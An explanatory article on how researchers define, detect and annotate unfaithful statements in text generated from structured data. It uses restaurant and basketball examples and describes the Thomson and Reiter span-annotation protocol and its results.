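# Measuring whether generated text stays faithful to its source data

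## What is data-to-text generation, and why is its accuracy hard to measure?

Data-to-text generation means producing prose from structured input, such as a table, a set of database records or a graph. It is used to write weather forecasts from measurements, match reports from sports statistics and one-line biographies from Wikipedia's fact boxes. Research on computer-written language began in the 1950s, and for decades engineers wrote the rules by hand. Most systems later used neural networks, which learn from examples. These networks wrote better prose, but they also produced fluent sentences that the data did not support.

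Such errors are convenient to study in data-to-text generation because the source is explicit and a reader can check every statement against it. A text is faithful to its data if it states only what the data support.

The data table for an invented restaurant, the Copper Kettle, has four records. A record is one unit of the input, usually an entity, an attribute and a value.

| Entity | Attribute | Value |
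|---|---|---|
| The Copper Kettle | type | restaurant |
| The Copper Kettle | food | Italian |
| The Copper Kettle | price range | cheap |
| The Copper Kettle | area | riverside |

Three programs might turn this table into three different sentences:

1. The Copper Kettle is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river.
2. The Copper Kettle is an expensive Italian restaurant in the riverside area.
3. The Copper Kettle is a cheap, family-friendly Italian restaurant in the riverside area.

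Sentence 1 is correct. Sentence 2 changes a value from "cheap" to "expensive". Sentence 3 adds that the Copper Kettle welcomes families, which may well be true but is not in the table.

Real systems make both mistakes. The E2E NLG Challenge, a public competition in 2017, had programs describe restaurants from records much like these. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reprints several outputs for a coffee shop named Cotto. One system called it a pub. Another gave it a low price range, though the data included no price. A crowd worker who could see the data scored these two sentences 82 and 85, and gave a fully correct sentence 100.

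### What to say and how to say it

A system has to decide "what to say" and "how to say it", as Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) put it in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*. Deciding what to say means choosing which records to include. A program can mention all four facts about the Copper Kettle, but a table of basketball statistics holds hundreds, and a readable report leaves most of them out.

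The second is a choice of words and sentences. *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with three facts about the astronaut John E Blaha: his birth date, his birthplace and his occupation, fighter pilot. The paper expresses them in one sentence: "John E Blaha, born in San Antonio on 1942-08-26 ...". To produce it, a writer has to name Blaha once instead of three times, use a single "born" for both date and place, choose "worked as" to express the occupation, and fit everything into one sentence, and each of these steps can change the meaning.

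Older systems made these decisions one after another, in separate modules. A neural network usually learns them together, so an engineer who finds a wrong fact in the output cannot easily trace it to one decision.

### Why templates were reliable and neural systems were not

A template is a sentence with blanks. Wiseman and colleagues wrote one for their basketball reports that begins with a player's name, followed by "scored" and the player's points, shots and rebounds. A program fills the blanks by copying values from the table, so it is unlikely to state a number that the table lacks, and it cannot omit a value that has a blank in the template.

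However, the guarantee covers only the blanks. The same template ended every report by saying that one team would next host the Dallas Mavericks and the other would visit the Bulls, whatever the schedule. Templates that a program collects from existing texts carry a similar risk. One such system in the restaurant competition covered its input worse than average, probably because its templates picked up noise from the training texts, as Dušek and colleagues suggest.

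Templates also take a long time to write and produce stiff text. Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text*, wrote templates by hand for facts about people but had time to cover only 75% of the training data. The rule-based system in *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) turned each fact into its own sentence, almost word for word, and judges marked it down for structure and fluency.

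A neural system has no blanks to fill. Its designers give it thousands of pairs, each consisting of some data and a reference text, which is a human-written text that serves as the model answer. The network reads the data and the words so far, and gives every word it knows a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network to make the reference text more probable, by reducing the quantity

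loss = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, data)

where wₜ is the word at position t in the reference text and the sum runs over all positions. Nothing in this formula singles out the words that carry facts. Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, who trained a network this way on Wikipedia biographies, observe that it treats a wrong nationality or occupation as no worse than a wrong "a" or "the".

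One example is Frederick Parker-Rhodes, a scientist whose fact box does not state his occupation directly. One version of the network described him as an Australian rules footballer who played for Carlton. It lacked an overall view of the fact box and defaulted to the most common occupation in Wikipedia for someone who has died. A version that used all the fields and words in the box correctly described him as a British computer scientist. Both versions were predicting the most likely continuation, and the two sentences are worded with equal confidence.

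Training pairs can teach a model to add facts that are not in its input, since reference texts often contain facts that their data lack. In one restaurant pair from *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026), the data listed "English" food at a "cheap" price, but the crowd worker wrote about Tuscan beef at £10.50.

Wiseman and colleagues compared the two approaches on basketball. They used a separate program to extract facts from each report and look them up in the game's records. About 99% of the facts it extracted from the template reports matched. For the neural systems the figure ran from 47% to 72%. One neural report had the Houston Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets, 49 to 49, and winning before a home crowd in Salt Lake City. (The 99% hardly reflects the made-up fixtures at the end of each template report, because the extractor looks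 for the kinds of fact that the statistics contain.)

Neural systems varied considerably. In the restaurant competition, the better ones generated several candidate sentences and ranked lower those that failed to express the input. One of these systems, Slug, placed first for overall quality. Larger networks first trained on large amounts of ordinary text improved the prose further. Yet *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) still called faithfulness the biggest challenge in the field.

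Human readers do not reliably notice invented or missing content. Judges in the restaurant competition rated how natural each sentence sounded, without seeing the data, and put a neural system called Sheff2 first. Other crowd workers compared its output with the data and found that only 26% of its sentences expressed all of the input and added nothing. Mahlaza and colleagues asked people to rate about 200 sentences and found no significant link between invented or missing content in the neural sentences and low ratings. One neural sentence, which said the footballer Nathan Paulse made his debut in "a 2-2 win over Manchester City", averaged 3.7 out of 5 for quality, against 4.3 for the template version. Only 29 raters passed that study's attention check, so a weak link could have gone undetected, but general quality ratings are clearly a poor way to find false statements.

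### Five datasets

Much of the research on better instruments uses the same few collections of data and text.

- E2E describes restaurants. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, give each input three to eight attributes, and the texts average about 21 words.
- WebNLG takes its input from DBpedia, a graph of facts drawn from Wikipedia. An input is one to seven triples, each with a subject, a property and an object, and averages about three by the count in *AGGGEN* (2021). The texts average about 23 words, according to Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*.
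- WikiBio, the collection of Lebret and colleagues, pairs 728,321 Wikipedia fact boxes with the first sentence of the matching biography. A box has about 20 fields and the sentence about 26 words.
- ROTOWIRE, from Wiseman and colleagues, pairs the statistics of a professional basketball game, 628 records on average, with a sportswriter's report of about 337 words.
- ToTTo starts from Wikipedia tables in which an annotator has highlighted the cells to describe. In Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, the median table has 87 cells, three of them highlighted, and the target is one sentence of about 17 words.

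These datasets leave a system very different amounts of freedom. In WebNLG, checkers judged whether each text contained "all and only the information from the data", so a system trained on it only has to decide how to word that information. ToTTo's highlighted table cells narrow the choice of content but don't fully determine the sentence. A ROTOWIRE system has to choose what to report from 628 records, and two good sportswriters would choose differently.

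### Precision, recall and agreement

Precision is the share of what a text or tool produces that is correct. Recall is the share of what it should produce that it does produce. Researchers apply both terms to texts and to the tools that look for errors in them, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

Content precision is the share of a text's claims that the data support, and content recall is the share of the required data that the text correctly states. Suppose a description of the Copper Kettle should cover all four records. Sentence 3 makes five claims, four of which the table supports, so its content precision is 80% and its content recall is 100%. Sentence 2 scores 75% on both. "The Copper Kettle is a restaurant" has a content precision of 100% but a content recall of 25%. A system can therefore avoid false statements by saying very little, and Dušek and colleagues noticed that systems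 that invented less tended to leave out more.

The detection precision of an error detector, whether a program or a person, is the share of its flags that are real errors, and its detection recall is the share of real errors that it flags. The three sentences contain two errors, "expensive" and "family-friendly". A crude checker might flag "expensive" and also "by the river", because the wording differs from "riverside". One of its two flags is a real error, so its precision is 50%, and it found one of the two errors, so its recall is also 50%.

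A published figure for content precision always depends on the detector used to measure it. The extraction program behind the basketball results was over 90% accurate when it classified facts, but it recovered only about 60% of the facts that the records would have allowed it to find. It gave the sportswriters' own reports a content precision of 92%, and that score does not separate the writers' mistakes from the program's. In the restaurant competition, a pattern-matching script found every output of one template system, TUDA, fully correct, while crowd workers judged 74% fully correct and reported added information in another 19%. Dušek and colleagues suspect that both results are unreliable, because the script's patterns probably fitted TUDA's few templates unusually well and nobody had checked the crowd workers' answers.

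Testing a detector requires a list of the real errors, and people have to draw it up. Researchers usually have several annotators do the same work and see how far they agree. The raw percentage flatters them when one answer is much commoner than the other. If two annotators each accept 90% of sentences at random, they will agree on 82% of sentences by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The statistic kappa removes the luck:

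kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If the two annotators agree on 91% of sentences and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement.

Fleiss' kappa is a variant that handles more than two people. Three ToTTo annotators chose exactly the same cells in 73.74% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.856, which counts as "almost perfect" on a common scale. The two figures are compatible because a single extra cell rules out an exact match. Kappa measures only consistency, so annotators who share a misunderstanding will still score well.

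### What a list of facts can settle

With structured input, an annotator or a program can list the permitted facts, such as the four for the Copper Kettle. A checker can then see whether each claim in a sentence is on the list and whether the sentence includes every listed fact. Parikh and colleagues argue that this structure often makes faithfulness easier to assess in data-to-text generation than elsewhere. When the source is a newspaper article, the checker must first work out what the article asserts.

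Checking a text against the list of facts doesn't fully measure its accuracy, because good texts do more than recite the list. They leave some facts out, which is an error only if the text should have included them, and for a basketball report no list determines which facts those are. Good texts also paraphrase. The restaurant data of Novikova and colleagues include a French restaurant at less than £20, which one person described as "perfect on the wallet" and another as serving wine and cheese at a low cost. The first description conveys the price fairly, but whether "French" justifies mentioning wine and cheese is a matter of opinion. Mahlaza and colleagues mention a record that gives Abigail McKern as the child of the actor Leo McKern. A neural system may write "son", which is false. The human author wrote "daughter", which is true but, like "son", adds a gender that the word "child" doesn't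 specify.

Texts also include facts that must be calculated from the data. In a game that ended 103–95, the winning margin was eight points, but the table may not list the margin, and a checker that only looks up values will then flag a correct statement as an error. Other statements are interpretations. The ROTOWIRE report of that game, between Atlanta and Miami, says that Miami's Hassan Whiteside "really struggled" and gives his figures: eight points, 12 rebounds and four successful shots out of 12. A checker can verify each number, but whether they amount to struggling depends on what one expects of Whiteside, which the table doesn't record.

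## When is a statement unfaithful to its data?

The statement that Whiteside "really struggled" is a borderline case, but researchers also disagree about plainer statements, because they differ on how much a reader may infer from the data and whether a true statement can be an error.

One basketball game is enough to compare their definitions. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, used it for their main example, a short report they assembled from fragments of the output of neural systems. The Memphis Grizzlies beat the Phoenix Suns 102–91 in Phoenix, after trailing 46–52 at half-time. Mike Conley scored 24 points for the Grizzlies and Marc Gasol scored 18. Isaiah Thomas scored 15 for the Suns.

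Suppose a program has to write a report of this game from every player's statistics, each team's points per quarter and a note that the Suns were at home. The data don't include the venue or the schedule of later games.

### Contradicted and unsupported statements

"Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies in scoring" is contradicted, because Conley has more points in the statistics. "The Suns will play the Sacramento Kings next" is unsupported, because nothing in the input confirms it or conflicts with it.

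Research papers usually call these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined the terms for summaries of news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, based on where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that the source lacks. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of president without saying that he held it. If a journalist then writes "President Obama", the phrase combines two things from the article, so Maynez and colleagues class it as an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true and the article does not contradict it.

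Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, instead call an unfaithful statement intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. By this test, "President Obama" would be extrinsic. In one of their examples, a table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. The statement that their record is 18–4 is intrinsic, and the claim that they have won six of their last seven games is extrinsic. This test is easier to apply to a table because the annotator doesn't have to guess where the words came from.

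The annotator has to decide whether the data is complete. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), a study of language models that describe structured data, includes a sample record for the Nokia 3310 phone that gives its colours as black, blue and grey. "The phone comes in red" contradicts the record if the list of colours is complete. If the phone might come in other colours, the statement is only unsupported.

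### Omissions

An omission is source content that the text should have expressed but did not. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) note in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* that researchers usually count both added and missing attributes as accuracy errors in simple tasks such as the restaurant descriptions. They argue that this approach cannot work for a match report, which has to leave out most of its data. They therefore judge the choice of content separately and do not count a missing fact as an accuracy error.

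Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*. They read about 300 papers on text quality, found the definitions inconsistent, and wrote their own. One of their test texts summarises a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and will call Brian after work. Three changes to this summary each lower its score on a different criterion. Deleting the phone call makes the summary less informative, adding that Brian has long experience of reviewing gadgets is a hallucination, and writing that Josh will not call Brian is a contradiction.

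### Is a lucky guess an error?

Any statement that the input does not support is an error under the in-the-data standard, whereas only false statements are errors under the real-world standard, which Thomson and Reiter prefer.

The two standards often agree. Thomson and Reiter's sample report includes the claim that "the Suns' next game will be on the road against the Boston Celtics". A program without the schedule can only guess, so the sentence fails the in-the-data standard even if it is true. It also fails the real-world standard, because the Suns' next game was at home against the Sacramento Kings. But if the game had been in Boston, Thomson and Reiter would have accepted the sentence, although the program would have been right "by almost sheer luck".

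In their other example, the program makes a guess that is more likely to be right. The data list a home game for the Grizzlies but give no location, and the program writes that the game took place in Memphis. This is nearly always true, but the league stages a few games elsewhere. The sentence is always an error under the in-the-data standard, but under the real-world standard it is an error only if the game was played in another city.

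Thomson and Reiter think the real-world standard is closer to what users want. In the 2023 paper, Thomson and colleagues don't want to penalise likely but uncertain inferences that turn out to be correct, because such inferences provide much of what a written summary adds to a table or graph. They suggest that in medicine a system might mark them with "probably".

They also have practical reasons. An annotator who knows basketball can check a claim on any sports website, without finding out whether the program's input contained the same fact. Different programs may receive different inputs, and if a program searches databases or the internet, it may be impossible to list its full input.

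Human writing also supports the real-world standard. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some written by neural systems and some by the BBC's journalists. The annotators found unsupported content in 77% of the journalists' sentences, about as often as in the systems'. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles, so they included facts that the articles did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that those facts were true. A standard that rejects any summary with unsupported content would fail about three-quarters of the journalists' sentences, so it measures something other than accuracy.

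However, when annotators in the same study looked up the systems' extrinsic hallucinations, more than 90% were wrong. Thomson and colleagues also report that statements their annotators could not check were almost always false when a neural system had written them. Lack of support may become a weaker sign of falsehood as systems learn more about the world. In the BBC study, 6.6% of the extrinsic hallucinations from a system first trained on large amounts of ordinary text were true, compared with 2.2% from one without that training.

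The argument from luck matters more for good guesses than for wild ones. A program that picks the next opponent at random from the league's 29 other teams will be right about once in 29 reports, so its errors will still show up under the real-world standard. But a program that always places home games in the home team's city will look almost perfect under that standard, and its developers may not learn that it is guessing until a game takes place somewhere else.

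Sometimes an annotator can check a text only against its data. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* had language models write weather forecasts, among other texts, from newly downloaded data. An annotator can check whether a forecast matches those data without knowing whether it will come true.

Unsupported statements may also do harm. Ji and colleagues observe that most researchers treat them with caution even when they could be true, because nobody can verify them from the source. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short promotional "highlights" that language models wrote from hotel descriptions. They estimated the business impact of 60 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors, 28 of which were errors. Statements that contradicted the description most often had the higher impact, followed by statements that could not be checked against it. The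 sample is small, but a guest who books a hotel because a highlight mentions a pool, which the description did not, has grounds to complain if there isn't one.

Faithfulness and factual accuracy conflict when the data are wrong. If a clerk enters 19 points for Gasol instead of 18, a program that copies the 19 is faithful to its data but factually inaccurate. Ji and colleagues distinguish the two properties, but they mention other work that treats the source itself as "the fact", which removes the distinction. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the variety of definitions to such assumptions about what counts as truth, and proposes to define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in a model's output. An evaluator who adopts that definition must still specify whether "the world" means the data table or the actual game.

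### How much inference is acceptable?

Even the in-the-data standard does not require a text to repeat the data word for word. Maynez and colleagues accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source, but it is difficult to decide which inferences qualify.

Arithmetic is the easiest case. The Grizzlies' half-time score is the sum of two quarters. A "double-double" means a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five statistics: points, rebounds, assists, blocks and steals. A reader can check this from the table even if the term doesn't appear there. Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues built a dataset, SciGen, from tables in scientific articles whose descriptions require this kind of calculation. Counting is similar. In an example from *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), a summary correctly mentioned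 three fugitives, although the article never gave the number.

Annotation guidelines need to say how much rounding is acceptable, or each annotator will decide privately. In another game that Thomson and colleagues describe, the Orlando Magic made 41 of 79 shots, which is listed in the table as 0.519. Few readers would object to "52%". "Orlando made half its shots" is slightly wrong, but "about half" is fine.

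Background knowledge is harder to limit. In *Curriculum Learning for Cross-Lingual Data-to-Text Generation With Noisy Data*, Hari, Gupta and Varma (2024) had the language model GPT-4 grade sentences written from Wikipedia tables. Their instructions allowed anything supported by the table "or by non-expert background knowledge". A sentence counted as "mostly faithful" if it needed some of this knowledge but contained nothing unsupported. Even so, GPT-4 was stricter than human evaluators about unsupported information.

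The same paper includes a borderline case. One record gives Chanida Sutthiruang's name, birth date and occupation, which is cricketer. The human-written text says "Thai cricketer", and Hari and colleagues mark "Thai" as not implied by the record, though many readers would guess it from the name. A reader's comment on the blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives a medical example. A record of type 1 diabetes justifies saying that the patient depends on insulin, but a record of type 2 does not. A doctor knows the difference at once, while a crowd worker may accept both statements or neither.

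Annotators may also need background knowledge to recognise a contradiction. One highlight in the hotel study listed views across the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai. Schmidtová and colleagues classed this as incorrect without needing the description to rule it out, since it is common knowledge that Dubai is not in New York.

### Evaluative words and misleading truths

An evaluative word can be plainly wrong. Thomson and Reiter mark "strong" as an error in a sample report's description of the Grizzlies' first half, because the team did badly and trailed by six points. But many such words have no agreed threshold. Reiter asks, for example, whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close". The purpose of the text also matters. Schmidtová and colleagues exempted praise because their highlights were meant to present hotels in a positive light, so they accepted "a local gem" even if nothing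 in the description supported it.

Annotators can also disagree about what a technical word means. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed about a sentence crediting a team's "frontcourt" because some took the word to mean two players and others three. A glossary did not fully solve the problem, since people who thought they knew the word did not look it up.

Other statements are literally true but misleading. The sample report gives Gasol's 18 points for the Grizzlies, then states that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Most readers would conclude that Thomas was Gasol's teammate, but he scored his 15 points for the Suns. Thomson and Reiter count this as a context error. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* has a "misleading" category for such cases and uses the Nokia record as its example. "It is available in black color" is true, but by omitting the other colours it suggests that the phone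 comes only in black. Reiter would go further and call any statement a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue.

Guidelines can also use the same label for different things. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, a statement is "not checkable" if the input does not show whether it is true, as with the sample sentence that the Nokia is made in Finland. Thomson and Reiter use the label only when an annotator cannot find the answer in any source within a reasonable time, so their annotators would look up where the phone was made. Two studies that report rates of uncheckable statements may therefore have measured different things.

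### Five sentences under three definitions

The table applies the definitions to the game in Phoenix. The middle column uses the rule of Hari and colleagues, who also accept non-expert background knowledge.

| Sentence | In the data | Data plus everyday knowledge | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Grizzlies won by 11 points. | Correct (102 − 91) | Correct | Correct |
| Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies in scoring. | Error: contradicted | Error: contradicted | Error: false |
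| The game took place in Phoenix. | Error: unsupported | Acceptable: the Suns' home city | Correct |
| The Suns will play the Sacramento Kings next. | Error: unsupported | Error: unsupported | Correct |
| Gasol scored 18 points for the Grizzlies, and Isaiah Thomas added 15. | Error only if the guidelines cover misleading statements | Error only if the guidelines cover misleading statements | Error for Thomson and Reiter: misleading |

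The in-the-data standard suits a developer who wants to know whether a program invents things, or to compare programs that receive the same input. Allowing everyday knowledge makes sense for short descriptions for the general public, where a strict annotator would flag harmless additions such as Phoenix. An editor deciding whether to publish a match report needs the real-world standard, because readers will not care which facts were in the table.

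An editor may also care more about some errors than others. Reiter points out that in a summary of a medical consultation, a false statement that the patient was vomiting does more harm than a false statement that the patient's wife was. A system that makes more errors can therefore be safer if its errors are minor.

Annotators can also record support and truth separately. Maynez and colleagues had annotators first mark the words that the article did not support and then, in a second round, use sources such as Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the summaries containing them were true. Li and colleagues similarly divide extrinsic errors into factual and non-factual ones. Checking truth takes more work, but it distinguishes the correct guess about Sacramento from the false one about Boston.

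## How do people find and label the errors?

Whichever definition researchers adopt, people have to apply it to real texts before anyone can test an automatic measure. Judges most often rate a text's overall accuracy on a scale or choose the more accurate of two texts, but neither method produces a list of errors.

Ratings are simple to collect, but Thomson and colleagues think they suit short texts better than long ones, because a report with many different errors is hard to score with a single number. A developer who sees a low score cannot tell whether the program miscopied a player's points or invented the next fixture. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, add that ratings estimate a system's average performance but usually don't show how bad its worst performance is. They cite the restaurant competition,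 in which systems with similar ratings behaved very differently.

Wiseman and colleagues showed people single sentences from basketball reports and had them count how many facts the game data supported and how many it contradicted. These counts give an error rate, but two people who each count one contradiction may have different facts in mind. Someone who sees only the sentence "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" also can't know that the sentence before it was about the other team.

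In span annotation, people mark the exact words that are wrong and give each marked span a category. Researchers can then compare two people's marks, recheck any of them later, and count errors by type or by position in the text. The work is slower. A simple count also gives a wrong weekday the same weight as a wrong winner, so some evaluators of machine translation have annotators label each error as major or minor.

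### The Thomson and Reiter protocol

Thomson and Reiter designed their 2020 protocol for texts of a few hundred words. They wanted a gold standard, a careful human list of errors that researchers could use to test cheaper methods. Annotators apply the real-world standard.

The researchers recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had the most success with highly rated workers who held a US bachelor's degree. Each candidate first annotated a text whose errors the researchers already knew, and passed by finding at least 70% of them. Of the 18 workers who took the test, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. One of the four who passed took no further work. The other three, all men aged 30 to 60 who regularly played or watched basketball, annotated every story.

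A pass mark of 70% is not very high for one person, so three people annotate each text and the researchers keep the majority's annotations. If each annotator independently found 70% of the errors, about 78% of the errors would be found by at least two annotators (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority rule also removes most false alarms, which the pass mark does not measure. Thomson and Reiter tried five annotators per text, but the results hardly changed and the cost rose.

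Annotators put each error into one of six categories:

- Number: an incorrect figure, in digits or in words.
- Name: an incorrect person, place, organisation or day of the week.
- Word: any other incorrect word.
- Context: a phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion because of the words around it.
- Not checkable: a claim that would take too long to check, or that nobody could check, such as what a player was worried about.
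- Other: a last resort, which some annotators overused in pilot tests.

Thomson and Reiter also tried categories closer to linguistic theory, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them.

Annotators can often correct a false sentence in more than one way. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points and had one rebound, while Solomon Hill scored 30 and had six. An annotator could correct "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" by changing both numbers or by changing only the name. The protocol tells annotators to choose the fewest corrections, so here they mark one name error instead of two number errors.

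The researchers then merge the three sets of marks by hand. They ignore small differences in length, such as "Boston Celtics" versus "the Boston Celtics", and fix marks that break the guidelines. For example, an annotator may call a wrong weekday a word error, or mark "30-20" as one error when both numbers are wrong. For any remaining disagreements, they record the majority opinion.

### Twelve errors in five sentences

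Thomson and Reiter's sample report on the Grizzlies' 102–91 win over the Suns has only five sentences, but they mark 12 errors in it.

| Marked words | Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "2", in the Grizzlies' record of 5-2 | Number | They had not lost a game. |
| "Monday" | Name | The teams played on a Wednesday. |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | Name | The venue was the US Airways Center. |
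| "strong", of the Grizzlies' first half | Word | They played badly and trailed. |
| "out-scored", of the same half | Word | The Suns scored more. |
| "59" | Number | The Grizzlies scored 46. |
| "42" | Number | The Suns scored 52. |
| "leading", of Marc Gasol | Word | Mike Conley led the team with 24 points. |
| "Isaiah Thomas added" | Context | Thomas played for the Suns. |
| "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | Not checkable | Sources give averages for a whole season, not up to a given date. |
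| "on the road", of the Suns' next game | Word | They were at home. |
| "Boston Celtics" | Name | The opponents were the Sacramento Kings. |

Four of the marks come from one false idea, that the Grizzlies won the first half. If an annotator corrected only the two numbers, the report would say the Grizzlies outscored the Suns 46–52, so the verb needs a mark too. In the sentence about Gasol, the annotator follows the fewest-corrections rule and marks only "leading", since his 18 points are accurate. Replacing Gasol with Conley would take two corrections, because the 18 points would also have to change to 24.

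An error count depends partly on how many words a false idea affects, so two systems with the same count may misinform readers to different degrees.

### Results for 21 stories

Thomson and Reiter applied the protocol to 21 basketball stories, seven from each of three neural systems. The stories averaged 289 words, and the annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per story.

| Majority category | Errors | All three annotators agreed | One annotator marked nothing |
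|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 21 |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No majority | 21 | 0 | 14 |

Fleiss' kappa for the error category was 0.79, which is high. However, the researchers calculated it after correcting marks that broke the guidelines, so the annotators' original marks agreed less.

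Annotators disagreed mostly because they overlooked errors. In 160 cases two annotators chose the same category and the third did not, and in 103 of those the third had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter found that most of these cases contained a real error that the third annotator had missed. On average, each annotator failed to mark about 12% of the errors on which the other two agreed. The true share is probably higher, because an error that only one person notices never enters a list based on majorities. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest instead keeping every mark that anyone makes and adding a category for marks that prove not to be errors.

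Agreement also varied by category. All three annotators agreed on 71% of the name errors but only 36% of the word errors. When an automatic detector's output differs from the gold standard, the mistake is more likely to be in the gold standard for a word such as "strong" than for a team's name.

Thomson and Reiter think a published sports story would need to contain fewer than one error on average, and a medical report that supports clinical decisions would need fewer than 0.001. When Thomson and colleagues later applied the protocol to stories by human writers, they found more errors than they expected, though far fewer than in the neural systems' stories.

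The same three annotators eventually marked 90 stories, and Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, analysed 60 of them in detail. Name errors rose sharply in the last sentence, where the systems usually generated text about the next game without having the schedule. The annotators marked 128 wrong weekdays. The system with the fewest number errors (5.5 per story) made the most context errors (1.7 per story, against 0.3 and 0.6 for the other two), a trade-off that an overall rating would have hidden.

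The protocol costs about $30 per story. Each annotator received $8, Amazon added a 20% fee, and screening added a little more. A researcher also spent about half an hour on each story. A thousand stories would cost about $30,000, so Thomson and Reiter recommend the protocol mainly for checking cheaper methods on a small sample.

### Difficult cases

The fewest-corrections rule fails when two corrections are equally short. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if the annotator changes the team to the 76ers or the player to Josh Richardson. For the 2021 study, Thomson and Reiter added an order of preference: name errors first, then number errors, then word errors. This order doesn't resolve the Embiid example, since both corrections change a name.

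One of the 2021 stories described a nonexistent player, "Dwyane Dragic", as the only other member of the Toronto Raptors to reach double figures, with 22 points off the bench. Two annotators took him for Goran Dragic and marked seven errors, including the team, because Dragic played for the Miami Heat. The third took him for Lou Williams, who played for the Raptors, and marked nine errors, seven of them in the statistics. The majority marked fewer errors, but Thomson and Reiter admit that it is not clear which reading is "correct".

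Van Miltenburg and colleagues offer several ways to handle such ambiguity. An evaluator can split the credit between the possible categories, count the error under all of them, or report ambiguous cases separately. They warn against guessing what went wrong inside the system, because nobody can reliably work that out from the text.

Some sentences are too garbled to correct. In one, a player "swatted away late in the fourth quarter" to give his team "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a record of 118-0. Annotators struggled to find separate errors in it. Thomson and Reiter considered adding a "nonsense" category but could not define it well and wanted to keep the list of categories short.

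The annotators sometimes disagreed about the word "led", as they did about "frontcourt". If one player has 25 points and nothing else, while a teammate has 22 points, ten rebounds and ten assists, the first led in scoring, but a reader could argue that the second led the team. In most of the marked cases, all three annotators agreed that "led" was wrong.

In other cases, annotators agreed that a sentence was false but not on how many errors it contained. One story stated that a player "led the bench" when he had started the game and played poorly. Some annotators counted one error, and others counted two because he neither led nor came off the bench. A wrong team name followed by "they" raises the same problem, because the pronoun also refers to the wrong team.

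Annotators in the 2021 study were told not to look back more than four games, to limit the time they spent checking. A player's average for the season so far therefore counted as "not checkable", although they could have calculated it from the earlier games.

Span annotation cannot mark omissions, because the text has no words to mark. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested both people and language models in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, and they list omissions and overall style among the things the method cannot handle. To find missing content, an evaluator needs a list of what the text should have included. Thomson and Reiter mention the Pyramid method, developed for summaries, which checks whether expected content is present but does not look for mistakes in unexpected content.

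### Cheaper annotation

Thomson and Reiter's workers marked errors in a Word document, but the researchers expected a purpose-built tool to be faster and to help annotators follow the rules. Kasner, Plátek and colleagues (2024) describe such a tool in *factgenie*. A researcher sets the error categories and the number of texts per annotator, writes instructions, and hosts the program at a public web address. Annotators highlight words in the browser, and the program can display the source data as tables or charts. It can also collect marks from language models in the same format, so researchers can compare them directly with people's.

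Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues used factgenie for their 2025 study. They hired crowdworkers to annotate 1,200 texts that language models had written about weather, phones and football matches. They kept the best 50 of the 230 people who took a qualification test.

Researchers measured how much two annotators' marks overlapped. If one person marks "Boston Celtics" (14 characters) and another marks "the Boston Celtics" (18), the second mark covers all of the first, while the first covers 78% of the second (14/18). Averaging these shares over all marks gives precision in one direction and recall in the other. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 0.88 in this example and would be 1 for identical marks.

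The crowdworkers' average F1 was only 0.21, or 0.13 when the categories also had to match. The researchers examined 108 of the crowdworkers' marks and judged 45.3% correct, which was comparable to the share for the language models they tested.

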